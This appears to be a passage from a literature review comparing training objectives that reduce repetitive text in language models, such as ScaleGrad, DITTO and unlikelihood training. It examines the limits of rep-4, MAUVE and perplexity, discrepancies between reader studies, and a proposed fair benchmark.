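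The most likely explanation for the differing ScaleGrad results is the strength of the penalty. In Lin and colleagues' trials on the validation articles, γ = 0.2 cut rep-3 by 59% and raised perplexity by 10%, while γ = 0.8, a much weaker penalty, cut rep-3 by 15% and raised perplexity by 1%. Li and colleagues used γ = 0.2, and their perplexity rose by 12%. Xu and colleagues' ScaleGrad perplexity was only 1% above the baseline's, so their penalty probably had a weaker effect, whatever γ they chose.

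ScaleGrad may also reduce repetition more when it is used from the start of training. With γ = 0.2, it cut rep-3 by 82% in Li and colleagues' model, which was trained with it from scratch, and by 66% in Lin and colleagues' GPT-2 medium, which already produced repetitive text before fine-tuning. The two models also differ in size, which could explain some of the gap.

The gap for DITTO is harder to explain. Unfamiliarity with the method seems an unlikely reason, because Huayang Li and Deng Cai are authors of both papers. (Zihao Fu, who proposed merging word pairs, is also an author of the later one, and that method cut greedy rep-4 by only 13% too.)

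Li and colleagues list their settings for the other methods they reran but not for DITTO, though they report that its penalty affected 25% of the training words. In Xu and colleagues' recipe, half of the updates use artificial loops, and nearly all the words in a long loop carry the penalty, so the share could approach 50%. A loop limited to 256 tokens has less room for penalised copies after the prefix and the first occurrence of the sentence. This could have weakened the training, but that is a guess.

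The kind of loop could matter as well, because DITTO removes duplicate sentences better than repeated phrases. Li and colleagues didn't report a count of duplicate sentences, which would have helped test this explanation.

### What rep-4 misses

Rep-4 depends on the length of the text. Suppose a baseline model writes 30 varied tokens and then repeats a ten-token phrase for ever. A changed objective merely delays the same loop by another 30 tokens. These are their scores at different lengths:

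| Length of continuation | Loop starts at token 31 | Loop starts at token 61 | Apparent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens | 0.30 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 tokens | 0.59 | 0.28 | 53% |
| 128 tokens | 0.68 | 0.44 | 35% |
| 500 tokens | 0.92 | 0.86 | 7% |

Neither model ever gets out of its loop, but the second appears to eliminate repetition when measured over 60 tokens and to barely reduce it over 500. The measured reduction changes a lot even between 100 and 128 tokens, so Li and colleagues' longer continuations may explain part of their weaker result for DITTO, but they can't explain the stronger result for ScaleGrad.

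Some evidence suggests that the methods do more than delay loops. Lin and colleagues tested ScaleGrad at several continuation lengths, Xu and colleagues did the same for DITTO, and both methods beat their baselines at every length. Token-level unlikelihood looks less impressive on long texts, since it raised the share of distinct four-token sequences only from 24% to 32% in Guan and Huang's 512-token test.

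Rep-4 also misses repetition in different words. The passage "The ship sank in May. In May the vessel went down. That May the boat foundered" gives the same information three times but has a rep-4 of zero. An objective that teaches a model to swap synonyms would lower rep-4 without making the text more informative.

The measures count some harmless repetition. One continuation from Jiang and colleagues' contrastive model is a track listing with "Digital download" in front of every song. Half of its tokens are repeats, but a real article could easily contain such a list.

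A text with a low repetition score can still be unreadable. Jiang and colleagues print two continuations with the same rep-1 score of 0.22. The one from the unlikelihood model with the higher learning rate ends in fragments such as "moult white bedt sun bedt", while the one from the contrastive model reads like an ordinary description of a species.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. If one text in a hundred has a rep-4 of 0.8 and the others have no repeats, the average is 0.008, the same as the contrastive model's score. Jiang and colleagues found that this model occasionally repeated itself heavily.

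### Results below the human rate

Most of these papers treat lower repetition as better. Xu and colleagues instead consider the model closest to human text the best, which changes the ranking when the program samples. With top-k sampling at k = 50, they measured a rep-4 of 0.016 for the likelihood baseline, 0.010 for DITTO, 0.005 for ScaleGrad and 0.0009 for the two unlikelihood penalties together. The human rate was 0.011. The baseline's rate is therefore closer to the human rate than those of ScaleGrad and the combined unlikelihood model.

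The same model can repeat less than human writers on one measure and more on another. Lin and colleagues tested their fine-tuned ScaleGrad model on film reviews. When it predicted the next token of a review, its top choice was one of the previous 128 tokens 34% of the time, while the human writer's actual next token was one of them 38% of the time. But in the text the model generated, rep-3 was 0.081, nine times the human rate.

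The human rate is also uncertain. On the WikiText-103 test articles, Li and colleagues report 0.003, Welleck and colleagues report 0.006, and both Jiang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report 0.011. Tokenisation can affect the rate, because a rare word that GPT-2 splits into four tokens produces a duplicate four-gram every time it recurs. The choice of passages probably matters too. Li and colleagues began each prefix at the start of a line, so their texts may contain fewer section headings, which WikiText marks with rows of equals signs.

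Neither reason explains why Xu et al. and Welleck et al. report different figures, since both counted whole words and cut the articles in the same way. Whether the contrastive model's rate of 0.008 is below the human rate depends on which of these figures is correct.

### Does MAUVE settle the matter?

MAUVE compares generated texts as a whole with human ones, so it could in principle detect problems that rep-4 misses. The MAUVE and rep-4 results conflicted sharply in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The model with both unlikelihood penalties repeated least but scored only 0.48 on MAUVE, against 0.77 for DITTO. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to text that drifted from the prefix.

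The low score seems specific to that model's greedy text. With nucleus sampling, the same model scored 0.94, equal to the likelihood baseline. All the models scored between 0.93 and 0.96 with this sampling, so MAUVE hardly distinguishes the methods in that setting.

It also isn't clear that unlikelihood generally does badly on MAUVE. In the figures Lu and colleagues borrowed for their comparison with Quark, unlikelihood scores 0.69 and the likelihood baseline scores 0.03, a far larger gain than Xu and colleagues found.

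MAUVE scores are not comparable between papers. Text decoded greedily from a likelihood-trained model scored 0.03 in Guan and Huang's test, 0.34 in Xu and colleagues' and 0.50 in Li and colleagues'. ScaleGrad raised the score by 0.40 in Xu and colleagues' test, where it removed half of the repetition, but by only 0.03 in Li and colleagues', where it removed most of it. The papers used different models and texts, and they may also have used different text lengths, numbers of texts and clustering settings, any of which can change the score.

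### The cost in perplexity

Token-level unlikelihood reduces repetition by similar amounts across the studies, but its effect on perplexity varies. Perplexity stayed the same in Li and colleagues' test, rose by 5% in Jiang and colleagues' and rose by 21% in Lin and colleagues'. The Jiang and Lin groups both fine-tuned a released GPT-2 and got nearly the same reduction in rep-3. Lin and colleagues used a larger model, shorter training texts and a higher learning rate, but none of these obviously explains why their perplexity rose about four times as much.

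The other methods have had fewer tests. With ScaleGrad, the rise was between 1% and 12%, roughly in line with how much repetition it removed. With repetition dropout, it was 29% on WikiText-103. With contrastive token learning, it depended on the length of the human text, at 4% on 512-token texts and 147% on 50-token texts. The 147% rise is more worrying because the 50-token texts and the continuations both lie within the first 150 positions, where training applied the contrastive term.

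DITTO appears to improve the model's predictions rather than harm them, since perplexity fell by 5%. A baseline with the same number of extra likelihood updates would show how much of that gain is due to DITTO.

When Li and colleagues restricted ScaleGrad to repeated words, perplexity rose by 6% instead of 12%. Applying it to a random selection of the same size raised perplexity by 5% but removed less repetition. The smaller rise in perplexity therefore comes mainly from penalising fewer words, while choosing the repeated ones makes the penalty more effective at reducing repetition.

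It makes more sense to compare methods at settings where they match on one measure, such as repetition, than at the settings their inventors recommend. Lin and colleagues did this for unlikelihood and ScaleGrad. They chose settings at which the two methods gave similar next-token repetition, and unlikelihood's perplexity was higher by 1.35 in one such pair and 2.58 in another. This is better evidence for ScaleGrad than its lower repetition alone, although the comparison comes from the group that invented ScaleGrad.

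### How the reader studies chose texts and raters

| | Raters | Texts | Compared with human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welleck and colleagues | Crowdworkers who had passed checks, and some researchers | Mostly beam search | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | Two native speakers | Greedy | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three crowdworkers for each pair | No text with a rep-4 above 0.05 | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Three fluent English speakers | Greedy and nucleus sampling | No |

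Two of these studies used filters with opposite effects, so a win rate of 60% means something different in each. Welleck and colleagues kept only crowdworkers who preferred human text to loops, which favours any method that avoids loops. Jiang and colleagues removed the loops, which takes away such a method's main advantage.

No two of the four studies compared the same pair of methods, so nobody has directly replicated a reader preference, but an indirect check is possible. Lin and colleagues' readers preferred ScaleGrad to token-level unlikelihood 70.5% of the time, and Xu and colleagues' readers preferred DITTO to ScaleGrad 68% of the time. If preferences combine by multiplying the odds (about 2.4 to 1 and 2.1 to 1), readers should prefer DITTO to token-level unlikelihood about 84% of the time, compared with the 80% that Xu and colleagues measured.

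The results agree surprisingly closely, given that the models and raters were different. This may be only because readers dislike loops and the three methods leave different numbers of them.

Some of the agreement between raters can also be due to chance. When Lin and colleagues' two readers compared ScaleGrad with the baseline, they agreed on 84% of the pairs. But two people who each chose ScaleGrad 84% of the time without reading the texts would agree on 73% of the pairs.

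### Newer models and other measures

Studies of newer models often count the texts that get stuck in a loop instead of averaging rep-4. Pipis and colleagues counted a text if a 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. If overlapping sequences count, a ten-token cycle reaches that threshold after about 220 tokens. The test would therefore miss most loops in a 100-token continuation, but it suits answers of up to 30,000 tokens. It counts a text the same way whether the loop began early or late, as long as the loop ran long enough to reach the threshold.

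Chen and Wang went further and computed the chance that a loop would repeat again directly from the model's probabilities. This measures how hard a loop is to leave, which rep-4 can't do. Neither approach captures mild repetition or paraphrase, so they complement rep-4 more than they replace it.

These studies don't show how the objectives tested on GPT-2 rank on a current model. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* tested unlikelihood on Qwen3 but did not compare it with ScaleGrad, DITTO or contrastive token learning. Li and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 changed the fine-tuning text but not the loss. The Qwen3 result suggests that unlikelihood can still reduce loops in a newer model, at least with carefully chosen examples.

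### An experiment that could rank the methods

A fair test would start every method from the same released model and use the same training text. Testing on GPT-2 small and medium would make the results comparable with those in the older papers, and testing on a small Qwen3 would show whether the methods still rank in the same order. The likelihood baseline should get as many updates as the other models. The comparison should also include hyperfitting, because it reduces loops without a new loss.

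Each method would need the same number of trials to choose its learning rate and penalty strength, and at least five training runs at the chosen settings. Researchers could then plot repetition against perplexity for each method. If one method produces less repetition at every level of perplexity, it is better on these two measures. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much loss of predictive accuracy a user can accept.

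Testing GPT-2 on continuations of 100, 500 and 900 tokens would show whether a method prevents loops or only delays them. All three lengths fit in the model's context with a 50-token prefix. Researchers should also report the repetition rate of the human-written text for the same passages and count how many generated texts end in a loop. They should test every model with greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling, because a penalty that improves greedy decoding can push repetition under nucleus sampling below the human rate.

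Readers should compare all the methods on the same prefixes, with human text among the options. They could judge a random sample of all texts to show which model is more useful as it stands, and a separate sample without loops to show whether the penalty has made the model's ordinary writing worse. Reliably detecting a true preference of 60 to 40 takes about 200 independent judgements per pair of methods, and detecting one of 55 to 45 takes nearly 800. Most of Welleck and colleagues' comparisons had fewer than 90 judgements.
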